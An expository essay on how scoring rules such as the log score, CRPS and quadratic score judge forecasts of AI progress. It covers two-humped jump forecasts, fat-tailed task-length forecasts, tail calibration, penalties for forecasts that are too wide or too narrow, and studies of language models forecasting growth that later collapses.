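A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the probability or density at the outcome. The log score is local, but the CRPS and the quadratic score are not. If the Jump forecaster spreads the same 10% from 60 to 100 instead of 40 to 100, and the outcome is again 50, the log loss rises from 6.4 to 30.0 because the second hump no longer covers the outcome. That is slightly worse than Trend's 29.9. The forecaster gets no credit for expecting a jump and takes the usual 0.105 penalty for putting less probability on the main hump.

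The CRPS stays at about 28. Nearly all of that loss comes from thresholds below 50, where the forecaster was too sure that the outcome would be lower. The loss at each of those thresholds depends on how much probability lies above it, so 10% between 60 and 100 scores about as well as 10% between 40 and 100. The loss is slightly lower with the moved hump, 27.9 against 28.0, even though that hump misses the outcome. The original hump puts some probability between 40 and 50, which is too low, and this adds slightly more to the loss than having the whole hump a little too high.

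Under the quadratic score, too, Jump's density at 50 accounts for only a small part of its gain over Trend at that outcome, 0.0033 out of 0.0139. The other 0.0106, about three quarters, arises because Jump's lower main peak makes the integral smaller. Jump would get that part at any outcome. With the hump moved to 60–100, Jump's loss at 50 is 0.046, still clearly better than Trend's 0.056.

As a result, both scores can favour Jump when no jump happens. At an outcome of 30, Jump has 10% less density than Trend, yet it has a better CRPS and quadratic score. If the Trend curve is right, Jump has the better CRPS in 18% of ordinary years, when the outcome is above about 17.5, and the better quadratic score in 36% of them, when the outcome is below about 8.5 or above about 17.5.

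This is consistent with the 5% break-even frequency, which already includes those years, but it matters a great deal if the Trend curve is wrong. Suppose the pace of progress doubles, so that outcomes follow a bell curve centred on 19 with the same standard deviation, and jumps never happen. Jump then beats Trend on average CRPS, 4.39 to 4.74, and on the quadratic score. Only the log score still favours Trend, by the usual 0.105. A forecaster with a good CRPS record on AI benchmarks may therefore have foreseen jumps, or may simply have been less wrong about ordinary acceleration. Analysts can distinguish the two by also scoring the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome would reach 40.

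### Should nearby probability count?

Statisticians disagree about whether a good score should be local, and both sides use forecasts with two humps to make their case. Gneiting and Raftery recount José Bernardo's 1979 argument that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to a small interval around the true value. Bernardo proved that for densities too, under some regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper rule that is local in this sense. Gneiting and Raftery call the principle debatable and point to atmospheric scientists who wanted scores to give credit for probability near the outcome. In their view such credit is "particularly desirable" for forecasts with several humps.

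Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, give an example in favour of scores that count distance from the outcome. Two forecasters predict the number of goals in a football match, and both give 35% to two goals, the correct number. One puts the rest of the probability close to two, while the other puts much of it on numbers far away. They get the same log score, but the first gets a better CRPS. Bosse and colleagues think this makes sense when forecasts inform decisions, since probability far from the outcome is arguably less useful. They accept that a local score, such as the log score, may suit scientific inference better.

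The same feature of the log score can also penalize a jump forecast. If the hump starts at 51 and the outcome is 50, the log loss is 30.0, and someone who gave a 10% chance to almost exactly what happened scores worse than someone who dismissed it. Forecasters can reduce this risk by widening the hump. If the forecaster with the hump from 60 to 100 takes one of the ten percentage points and spreads it from 20 to 100, the log loss at 50 falls from 30.0 to 9.0, but the loss rises by about 0.05 when the outcome is between 60 and 100. Few forecasters could honestly say that a jump to 60 is plausible and a jump to 50 practically impossible, so the wider hump is probably closer to their real belief.

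Du argues the opposite, using two forecasts that have the same two-humped shape but different centres. The outcome falls in the gap between one forecast's humps and on a hump of the other. The forecast with almost no probability at the outcome gets the better CRPS. This happens because, for a given forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome is at the median, the point with half the probability on each side, even if the forecast gives that point no probability.

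The same thing can happen with benchmark scores. One forecaster expects a score near 10 or near 50, and another expects a score near 30 or near 70, each with equal chances. Each hump is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the actual score is 30.

| Forecast | Density at 30 | Log loss | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 10 or near 50 | 0.00003 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Near 30 or near 70 | 0.040 | 3.2 | 10.6 |

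The forecaster who gave the outcome about 1,500 times as much density has the worse CRPS. Du adds that averaging over many outcomes doesn't help. If the outcomes always fell close to one value and someone adjusted the centre of a two-humped forecast to get the best average CRPS, that value would end up in the middle of the gap between the humps. The forecast would then give almost no probability to the actual outcomes.

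Du's example doesn't necessarily contradict Gneiting and Raftery's claim about forecasts with several humps, because they mean different things by distance. The CRPS falls whenever the cumulative distribution moves closer to the outcome at every threshold, but neither forecast in the table is closer than the other at every threshold. The first is always about 20 points out, whereas the second is nearly right half the time and 40 points out the other half, so their average distances are almost the same. Du points out that Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, whose 1970 work is the origin of the claim that such scores are sensitive to distance, used a restrictive definition of distance and acknowledged that the claim fails under another definition.

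Someone whose costs grow in proportion to the size of the error, such as a company deciding how much computing power to order, might reasonably be indifferent between those two forecasts. A researcher who wants to know which theory of AI progress is right should care about the difference, because the outcome was nearly impossible under one of them. That supports using the log score to judge whether people foresaw jumps. Du doubts that practical uses justify the CRPS at all, because if the costs are known, one can score forecasts by those costs directly.

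The Jump forecast avoids Du's worst case because it puts only 10% in the second hump, which leaves its median, 13.7, well inside the main one. The problem becomes serious as the humps approach equal size, as they might if a forecaster thinks human-level AI will come either very soon or after a long wait. An outcome in the middle would then give that forecaster a better CRPS than the forecast deserves.

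Du's other objection is that converting the quantity to another scale changes the difference between two forecasters' CRPS, and can change which of them wins, while the difference between their log scores stays the same. In Du's example, two two-humped forecasts of wind speed are converted to forecasts of wind power by cubing the speed. For speeds between 11.5 and about 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS on speed and the other has the better CRPS on power. Organisers of a contest scored with the CRPS therefore have to choose the scale in advance. Converting the scale leaves the average break-even frequency at half the hump, but it changes how much each jump counts.

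### Compromises and tests

Some rules give partial credit for near misses while staying close to the log score. Until its 2018/19 edition, FluSight used a rule that took the logarithm of the total probability within a fixed number of bins of the outcome. This would help a forecaster whose hump starts at 51 when the outcome is 50, but the rule isn't proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks 49, 50 and 51 are equally likely, and the rule counts one bin on each side. Unlike the honest forecast, putting all the probability on 50 then guarantees a perfect score.

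Another option is to loosen the definition of local so that a score can also use the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) studies such rules, including the Hyvärinen score, which uses the slope and curvature of the logarithm of the density. These rules are useful for fitting statistical models but unsuitable for jump forecasts. Making a separate hump ten times as large raises the logarithm of its density by the same amount everywhere in the hump, so the slope and curvature don't change. For smooth, well-separated humps, a forecaster who gave the jump 1% and one who gave it 50% would get almost the same score.

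According to the same work, local and non-local proper rules "generally yield comparable results", including on its own weather data. That is reassuring for forecasts that broadly resemble each other, but much less so for Trend and Jump. When jumps happen 3% of the time, Jump has the better average log score, and Trend has the better average CRPS and quadratic score.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how quickly the better forecaster can be identified. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) draws on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test with the same rate of false alarms detects this more often than one that compares their total log scores, which is equivalent to using the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened.

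In the running example, suppose Jump is right and Trend gives a 1% probability to the range from 40 to 100. The expected gap in average loss reaches two standard errors after about 100 independent questions under the log score, 190 under the CRPS and 340 under the quadratic score. The quadratic score needs the most questions because ordinary outcomes add so much noise. Under that score, the gap between the two forecasters' losses varies with how close each outcome is to 13, which is unrelated to jumps. The log score doesn't have this noise because Jump's extra loss is the same on every question without a jump.

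## What happens when the outcome has a fat tail?

If a quantity has no upper limit, a forecaster who takes jumps seriously may give the forecast distribution a fat tail instead of a second hump. An example is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person.

Suppose the best system can complete 10-hour tasks, and a question asks for the figure a year later. A forecaster thinks in doublings and expects k of them on average. Small numbers of doublings are the most likely, and the chance of more than n is e^(−n/k). In hours, this forecast is a power law:

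chance of exceeding y hours = (10/y)^α, where α = 1/(k ln 2)

A smaller α means a fatter tail. The table gives the losses such a forecaster should expect if the forecast is exactly right.

| Average doublings | α | Median (hours) | 1-in-100 outcome (hours) | Expected log loss | Expected CRPS (hours) | Share of expected CRPS from the top 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 3 | 13 | 46 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 17% |
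| 0.96 | 1.5 | 16 | 215 | 3.6 | 15 | 41% |
| 1.31 | 1.1 | 19 | 658 | 4.1 | 92 | 78% |
| 1.44 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 4.3 | infinite | – |
| 2 | 0.72 | 26 | 5,900 | 5.0 | infinite | – |

The last row has an infinite mean, even though the expected number of doublings in a year is only two. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) shows that a power law has a finite mean only if α is above 1. The mean is infinite because the chance of many doublings declines slowly. If the forecaster used a bell curve for the number of doublings instead, the mean in hours would be finite.

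### Why the log loss stays finite and the CRPS does not

Under this forecast, the log loss at an outcome of y hours is ln(10/α) + (α + 1) ln(y/10), so each tenfold increase in the outcome adds the same amount. The average of ln(y/10) is 1/α, so the expected loss is ln(10/α) + 1 + 1/α, which is finite for every α. A forecaster who uses the wrong power, β, also has a finite expected loss, higher by β/α − 1 − ln(β/α). A bell curve in hours does worse because its log loss grows with the square of the outcome, which makes its expected loss infinite when α is 2 or less.

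The CRPS grows in proportion to the outcome. Let M be the median of any forecast. At every threshold between M and a higher outcome y, the forecaster gave at least a 50% chance to the outcome being lower, so the squared gap is at least ¼. The CRPS is therefore at least (y − M)/4. If the outcome's mean is infinite, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, including the true distribution. *Scoring rule nets* (2024) uses an upper bound: the CRPS never exceeds the size of the outcome plus the average size of a draw from the forecast, so the expected CRPS is finite when both means are. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) describes the CRPS as proper when all the distributions under consideration have finite means.

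Any average an organiser computes will be finite, but it won't converge as questions are added. With α at 1, a perfect forecaster's typical average CRPS rises by about 23 hours each time the number of questions grows tenfold. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes similar failures of standard methods in finance, where the usual measure of how much capital a bank should hold can be infinite.

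Real quantities arguably all have upper limits, and a limit makes the expected CRPS finite, but its value then depends on the limit. With α at 1 and task length limited to a million hours, about 500 working years, a perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is 105 hours. With a limit of a billion hours it is 174, although the two cases would look the same in any ordinary set of outcomes. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) discusses quantities, such as war casualties, whose upper limit is so high that the data look as if they had an infinite mean.

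Extreme outcomes start to dominate the expected CRPS long before the tail is fat enough to make the mean infinite. With α at 1.5, the top 1% of outcomes account for 41% of the expected CRPS. A perfect forecaster's loss is 2.6 hours if the outcome is at the median, but 959 hours if it is 1,000 hours, a level that outcomes have a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching. If forecasters choose which questions to answer, their average scores may mostly reflect who happened to answer the question with the extreme outcome.

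The problem is smaller when forecasters answer the same questions, because most of the huge loss is common to all of them. If α is above ½ in both the true distribution and the forecast, the expected gap between a forecaster's score and a perfect forecaster's is finite even when both expected losses are infinite. But sharing most of the loss also limits the credit a forecaster gets for predicting a fat tail. At an outcome of 1,000 hours, a forecast with α = 1.5 has a CRPS 23 hours lower than one with α = 3, and at 100,000 hours its CRPS is only 27 hours lower. Under the log score, the fat-tailed forecast's advantage more than doubles between those outcomes, from 6.2 to 13.1.

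### Taking logarithms first

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, faced a similar problem with COVID-19, since epidemics also grow exponentially. They recommend taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS, and reporting the result alongside the ordinary score. With base-2 logarithms, task length and the loss are both measured in doublings. A perfect forecaster's expected loss is then k/2 doublings, which is finite in every row of the table. The top 1% of outcomes account for 8% of that loss for any α.

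Suppose one person predicts 20 hours and another predicts 80, both with certainty, and the outcome is 40. The ordinary CRPS is 20 for the low forecast and 40 for the high one, although each misjudged growth by one doubling. On a base-2 log scale, the CRPS is 1 for both. More generally, Bosse and colleagues show that the ordinary scale penalises underestimating a growth rate less than overestimating it by the same amount, while the log scale penalises both equally.

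The same shift appears with full distributions. Suppose the correct average is one doubling, a cautious forecaster expects half a doubling, and a bold one expects two. The table shows how much worse each scores, on average, than a perfect forecaster.

| Score | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS in hours | 1.4 | 10.7 |
| CRPS in doublings | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Log score | 0.31 | 0.19 |

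The bold forecaster's penalty is nearly eight times the cautious forecaster's when the outcome is measured in hours, and twice as large as the cautious forecaster's when it is measured in doublings. The cautious forecaster does worse under the log score, which gives the same comparison on either scale.

Bosse and colleagues tested the idea on seven models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries between March 2021 and December 2022. On the ordinary scale, the largest losses came from models that predicted further growth after a wave had peaked. The log scale gave a heavier penalty for failing to foresee a new wave while numbers were still low. The models' ranking on any single forecast usually stayed much the same, but their average rankings changed considerably, and one model that often overshot moved up. For AI progress, the log scale would likewise penalize forecasters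 more for missing a jump that starts from a low level.

Converting forecasts and outcomes to a log scale before computing the CRPS keeps the score proper, because it only redefines the question. Taking logarithms of finished CRPS values makes the score improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident forecasts then scored best. Zero has no logarithm, so the usual solution is to add a small constant to every number, but the constant's size affects the results. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest countries in the COVID-19 data counted the most. This problem doesn't arise for task lengths, which are always above zero, but it can for a new company's revenue.

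The log scale is also the wrong choice for someone who cares about absolute amounts. A company buying computing power loses far more money if it misjudges a large order by half than if it misjudges a small order by half, but a log scale counts both errors as the same size.

### Questions on different scales

Suppose a contest asks about task length next month and in two years, and the right forecasts are bell curves with standard deviations of 1 hour and 100 hours, respectively. One forecaster makes the short-range curve twice as wide as it should be, and another makes the long-range curve 20% too wide. Each gets the other curve exactly right. The first forecaster's relative error is far larger, but it adds only 0.09 hours to the expected CRPS loss, while the second's adds 0.51. Under the log score, the first forecaster's expected loss rises by 0.32 and the second's by only 0.03.

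Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured relative to the true spread, costs the same whether that spread is large or small. The log score has this property. Under the CRPS, the cost grows in proportion to the spread, so the least predictable questions largely decide the ranking. Their alternative, the scaled CRPS, uses the same two average distances as the ordinary one. With X and X′ as two independent draws from the forecast and y as the outcome, the loss is

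(average distance from X to y) / (average distance from X to X′) + ½ ln(average distance from X to X′)

Dividing by the forecast's spread reduces the penalty for a large error if the forecaster expected large errors. The logarithm stops forecasters from exploiting this by claiming enormous uncertainty. In the example, the extra losses are 0.14 and 0.01, in the same order as under the log score.

In *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) apply the same correction to the threshold-weighted CRPS, which gives more weight to high thresholds. Their score is scale invariant only in the region of interest, such as very large outcomes. They had rainfall forecasts in mind. Places with little rain build smaller drains, so accurate forecasts of extremes matter as much there as in rainy places.

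Neither score solves the problem of an infinite mean, because the average distance from the forecast to the outcome is still infinite. Scale invariance is also not always desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of forecasting disease cases in counties of different sizes, where weighting the counties equally would give each person in a small county more weight. Bosse and colleagues add that the scaled CRPS is hard to interpret, whereas a loss measured in doublings is easy to understand.

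### Can an average score tell one tail from another?

Brehmer and Strokorb prove that a strictly proper score can't reliably show which forecaster has the tail right, even though, with enough questions, the true distribution will score better than any particular wrong one.

Their result uses tail equivalence. Two distributions have equivalent tails if the ratio of their chances of exceeding a level approaches a positive, finite number as that level rises. The result applies to any proper score with finite expected losses and any true distribution G, provided that the permitted forecasts include one with a heavier tail than G, as well as every mixture of permitted forecasts. Then for any margin, however small, some permitted forecast has an expected loss within that margin of the best possible, even though its tail isn't equivalent to G's.

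The proof mixes a little of the heavier-tailed distribution, F, into the true one. Call the mixture F_λ, with a share λ of F and 1 − λ of G, and write S(P, Q) for the expected loss of forecast P when Q is true. If the mixture itself were true, a proper score would favour it over G. Writing out both expected losses and rearranging gives

S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The right-hand side shrinks to zero with λ. But however small λ is, the heavier tail eventually takes over at high enough levels.

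In the task-length example, suppose the true distribution is a power law with α = 3, and the forecast mixes in 0.1% of a power law with α = 1. The expected log loss rises by less than 0.001 per question, but the forecast probability of exceeding 10,000 hours is 1,000 times too high, and that of exceeding a million hours is ten million times too high. The same argument applies to α itself, because a mixture takes its α from the component with the heavier tail. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that asking forecasters to report α directly wouldn't help, since no score for α alone always makes the true value the only best answer.

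Combining several scores doesn't solve the problem either, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*.

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) had already proved a similar result for the CRPS and its threshold-weighted versions in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*. Their proof uses a forecast that matches the true distribution up to a high level but has a thinner tail above it. The higher that level, the smaller the effect on the expected score. With α = 3, a forecaster who rules out every outcome above 100 hours worsens their expected CRPS by only 0.00002 hours, even though such outcomes have a 1-in-1,000 chance. Their expected log loss is infinite, but the mistake shows up in their log score only once such an outcome occurs.

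Taillardat and colleagues also give an example with larger errors. One forecaster roughly doubles the true extreme levels and another roughly halves them. They put both expected CRPS values at about 0.7 and conclude that the score can't separate the two. This is somewhat overstated, since their formula gives 0.79 for doubling and 0.68 for halving, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution. Over enough questions, the forecaster who halved the extremes would get the better score.

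Ólafsdóttir and colleagues doubt that these results count against scoring extremes in general. The same trick works on ordinary properties such as variance. Mixing a tiny share λ of a suitable distribution into a forecast can give it almost any variance while barely changing its expected score. In their view, no method can evaluate a forecast in a region where there are no data. With n questions, if nλ is small, probably none of the outcomes will come from the added distribution.

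This reply is convincing for most practical questions. Given enough cases, a proper score can be used to evaluate forecasts of the chance of exceeding 1,000 hours, and Brehmer and Strokorb acknowledge that users are often interested in a high but specific level like this. The negative results matter more when someone uses a good average score as evidence about outcomes far beyond any yet seen.

### Looking only at the largest outcomes

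Taillardat and colleagues propose studying the whole distribution of CRPS values instead of their average. When an outcome is very large, the CRPS is nearly as large as the outcome, so if a forecaster gives the same base-rate forecast every time, the upper tail of their CRPS values matches that of the outcomes. The scores of a forecaster who knows more about each case will depart from this pattern. Their index measures this departure among cases above a high threshold, and runs from 0 for the base-rate forecast towards 1 for the most informative.

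The index rewards any departure, including a bad one. In a simulation of a million forecasts, a forecaster who always exaggerated scored better than one who knew the true distribution. Taillardat and colleagues therefore apply it only to forecasters whose stated probabilities match the outcomes. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues find the idea useful but say it is unclear how to turn it into a general rule for ranking forecasters.

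Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, still average the scores but apply them only to ratios of the largest outcomes. They take the k largest outcomes and divide each by the (k+1)th largest. If the outcomes have a power-law tail, these ratios also follow a power law with the same α, at least approximately. A difference in α that was hard to detect in the far tail now affects the whole distribution being scored, so an ordinary proper score can detect it.

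Suppose the five largest outcomes are 120, 150, 210, 340 and 900 hours, and the next largest is 100. Dividing each of the five by 100 gives ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2.1, 3.4 and 9, whose logarithms average 0.95. The average log loss for a forecaster with power α is −ln α + (α + 1) × 0.95, which is 1.9 for α = 1 and 2.7 for α = 3. The loss is lowest at α = 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger show that this value matches the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how fat a tail is.

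If k, the number of high outcomes used, is too small, the result is noisy. If it is too large, it includes ordinary cases that provide little information about the tail. The suggested approach is to try a range of values and rely on the part where the ranking is stable. The score is now guaranteed to reward honest forecasts only of the tail's shape. Dividing by a high outcome removes all information about how often high outcomes occur, so a forecaster could misjudge the frequency of jumps a hundredfold without penalty. The theory also assumes that all outcomes come from one unchanging distribution. In simulations, changes in scale made little difference, but with AI progress the shape of the tail could also change from year to year.

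### Tail calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Allen and colleagues extend it to the tail with two checks on outcomes above a high threshold t.

The occurrence check compares how often outcomes exceed a threshold t with how often the forecasts implied they would. It divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above 1 means the forecaster gave extreme outcomes too little probability.

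The severity check asks whether outcomes above the threshold are as large as the forecaster expected in such cases. For each one, compute

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The value z is the probability the forecaster would have given to an outcome of y or lower if told that the outcome exceeded t. If the forecasts are right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a threshold of 100 hours and an outcome of 400 hours, z is 0.75 with α = 1 and 0.98 with α = 3. A run of values as high as 0.98 would show that the forecast's tail is too thin.

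The formal definition combines the two. Forecasts are probabilistically tail calibrated if, for every u between 0 and 1,

(chance that Y > t and z ≤ u) / (average forecast chance of exceeding t) → u

as t rises towards the highest possible outcome Y. Both checks are necessary. Someone who gives every level above t ten times too much probability passes the severity check perfectly, because the factor of ten cancels in z. Someone else might predict the right number of extremes overall but have no idea which cases they will occur in, and so misjudge how large they will be.

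Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts from 112 European weather stations. They compared two ways of correcting the raw forecasts, one using a thin-tailed logistic distribution and the other a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, but its tails were much too thin. The other version was well calibrated, including in the tail. An organiser who looked only at the average CRPS would have picked the worse forecasts of heavy rain.

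The highest threshold, 15 mm, was near the 99.5th percentile, leaving roughly 400 cases from the full set. Even then, the statistical tests gave mixed results for the better method at some thresholds, and they assumed that neighbouring stations were independent. The simulated examples used a million cases.

Forecasts of AI progress offer far less data than this. With 100 independent questions and a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold on each, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually see between 4 and 16 extreme outcomes, so the occurrence ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 by chance alone. Narrowing that range to 0.8 to 1.2 takes about 900 questions, or about 10,000 if the chance of exceeding the threshold is 1%. With 100 questions, the severity check would have only about ten values of z to use, and dependence between AI questions would weaken both checks further.

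Organisers can at least pool questions about different quantities, because Allen and colleagues allow the threshold to vary from one forecast to the next. For AI progress, organisers could set each threshold at four times the level that the past trend implies, before anyone makes a forecast. Passing the checks doesn't show that a forecaster can tell when a jump is coming, since someone who always gives the correct base rate would pass them too.

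## Is a forecast that is too wide punished as much as one that is too narrow?

Forecasters who take jumps seriously usually report wider distributions than those who extend the trend, and either group can get the width wrong. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that, when the centre is right, the CRPS penalizes a spread that is too large by some factor more than one that is too small by the same factor. They also prove that the quadratic score penalizes the spread that is too small more, as does the log score for bell curves and several other shapes, but not for all shapes.

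### Twice as wide and half as wide

Suppose benchmark scores follow the Trend curve, with mean 13 and standard deviation 5. Two forecasters get the mean right, but one reports a standard deviation of 10 and the other 2.5. The table shows how much each mistake adds to the expected loss.

| Score | Twice as wide (10) | Half as wide (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Quadratic | 0.013 | 0.027 |
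| Log | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The proof for the CRPS uses two facts. First, the extra loss from a wrong forecast is a squared distance between the forecast and the true distribution, and this distance is symmetric. Second, the CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so stretching both distributions by a factor of two doubles the distance. If the true spread is 5, a forecast with a spread of 10 therefore has twice the extra loss of one with a spread of 2.5, because the distance between spreads of 10 and 5 is twice the distance between spreads of 5 and 2.5. The same argument works for any factor and any shape of distribution, so a forecast three times too wide has three times the extra loss of one three times too narrow. Under the quadratic score, stretching both distributions divides the distance by the stretching factor, so the forecast that is too narrow has the larger extra loss.

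The log score needs a separate proof because its extra loss is not the same in both directions. For bell curves with the right mean, the extra loss is ln r + 1/(2r²) − ½, where r is the stated spread divided by the true one. As r shrinks, the middle term grows very quickly, because outcomes land far out in the tails of a curve that is too narrow. Buchweitz and colleagues find that the log score also penalizes too little spread more than too much for the exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions. For the Cauchy distribution, which has very fat tails, it penalizes the two errors equally. For the inverse gamma, which also has a fat upper tail, it penalizes overestimating the scale more than underestimating it. For power laws, the relevant error is in α, and the log score penalizes a tail that is too thin more than one that is too fat, as it did for the cautious and bold forecasters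 of task length.

The CRPS and the quadratic score penalise a forecast centred five points too high as much as one centred five points too low. The log score does too if the true distribution is symmetric.

For quantities that start at zero, such as task length, the theorem applies to the whole forecast. Doubling every level in a correct forecast raises the CRPS by twice as much as halving every level does. Giving high thresholds more weight widens this gap. If the weight is proportional to the threshold, doubling adds four times the penalty that halving does. If the weight is one divided by the threshold, doubling and halving add the same penalty, and the score equals the CRPS computed on a log scale. But equal shifts up and down, in hours, then no longer add the same penalty. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no choice of weights makes the penalties symmetric for both kinds of error.

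### Widening the curve or adding a hump

A forecaster who wants to allow for jumps could double the width of the Trend curve instead of adding a second hump. In ordinary years, the wider curve's CRPS penalty is about the same as the Jump forecast's, 0.46 against 0.44. But if the outcome is 50, the wider curve scores only 2.8 points better than Trend, while the Jump forecast scores 6.2 points better. The table shows how often jumps to 50 would have to happen for each forecast to beat Trend.

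| Score | Trend curve made twice as wide | Second hump of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| CRPS | 14% | 6.6% |
| Quadratic | 32% | 5% |

Widening the forecast does worse than adding a separate hump under every scoring rule considered, because most of the probability it moves goes to outcomes unrelated to jumps, including scores well below 13. Even at twice the width, the curve gives only about a 1-in-300 chance to a score of 40 or more. The CRPS's penalty for excess width therefore falls mainly on forecasters who express their belief in jumps as general uncertainty. A separate hump is also penalized, but it puts more of the moved probability on jumps.

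### Re-ranking real contests

Buchweitz and colleagues checked whether these asymmetries affect real rankings, using the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from dozens of teams. They compared ten leading forecasters. The log score ranked the four with the widest forecasts two places higher on average than the CRPS did, and none of them lower. It ranked the four with the narrowest forecasts 1.75 places lower on average, and none of them higher. Switching from the log score to the CRPS moved one forecaster from sixth to second and another from fourth to eighth. The Hub's combined forecast came first under both.

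The M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast retail sales, gave a similar result. Among the 50 best teams, whose forecasts the organisers published, wide forecasts generally ranked higher under the log score and narrow ones under the CRPS.

These re-rankings don't show which forecasters had the right width. A team with wide forecasts may have been too uncertain, or it may have been the only one uncertain enough. Both contests also collected quantiles rather than full distributions, so the researchers had to add their own tails before computing the log score.

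A third test, on temperature extremes from 30 climate models, comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers corrected the centre of each forecast and then reversed its error in width, so that a forecast 1.5 times too wide became 1.5 times too narrow. Changing forecasts from too wide to too narrow improved the average CRPS for all 30 models, while changing them from too narrow to too wide improved the average log score for all 30.

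### Preparing for a change in the world

The asymmetries also affect forecasters who know how much scores varied in the past but suspect that this will change. Suppose the standard deviation of benchmark scores has always been 5, but next year it will be either 10 or 2.5, with equal chances. For a forecaster who has to report a single bell curve centred on 13, the best standard deviation is 7.3 under the log score, 5.7 under the CRPS and 4.3 under the quadratic score.

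When the true spread is uncertain, a slightly wider forecast lowers the expected CRPS loss, even though the CRPS penalizes excess width more when the truth is fixed. A forecaster who stays at 5 loses an extra 0.46 if the true spread turns out to be 10, but only 0.23 if it turns out to be 2.5, so widening the forecast helps on average. The improvement is only about 0.01 points on an average loss of 3.9. Under the log score, the adjustment is much larger and lowers the expected loss by 0.19.

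Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging and prove versions of it for several families of distributions. They assume the forecaster knows only that the spread is equally likely to grow or shrink by any given factor. Hedging doesn't contradict propriety. In the example, an equal mixture of the two possible curves beats any one bell curve under all three scores, but a forecaster must know the two possibilities to report it. Someone who thinks AI progress may become either smoother or more erratic, and can say how likely each is, should report the mixture. If they can only adjust the width of a standard curve, they should widen it under the log score or the CRPS and narrow it under the quadratic score.

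### Language models that followed the growth

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) show how much the choice of score can matter when growth suddenly stops. They asked up to 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, to make forecasts in several settings. They measured the rank correlation between the models' accuracy and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This correlation is 1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

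*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested models' forecasts mainly in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Computer-controlled players played each game to turn 60, and the researchers gave the models a written report on the state of the world and its history. The questions looked ahead in steps of 30 turns, as far as turn 270. For each quantity, such as the money in a civilization's treasury, a model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

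More capable models had better CRPS at the shortest horizon (correlation +0.67) but worse CRPS at the longest (−0.42). They did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, scored with the Brier score (+0.45). The negative correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02, but it stayed negative when the researchers dropped any one of the seven companies whose models they tested.

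The reversal came from quantities that can collapse. At the longest horizon, correlations were negative for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, although only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. They were positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for a civilization's overall score.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics. They gave the models 60 days of rising case numbers, without labels, and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. Between days 70 and 149, an intervention cut transmission by 30 to 70%, and cases later declined. As a control, the researchers used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped. They also tested the models on real data.

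| Data | Rank correlation of capability with accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| Straight-line growth with a permanent drop | +0.70 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
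| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | +0.14 |

The capable models therefore did worse only when the sudden drop followed accelerating growth, which they recognised and extended. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had broken off. The measles result is better evidence, since it covers all 1,339 state-level seasons with enough data, whether mild or severe. The capable models did better at first there too, with a correlation of +0.64 two weeks ahead.

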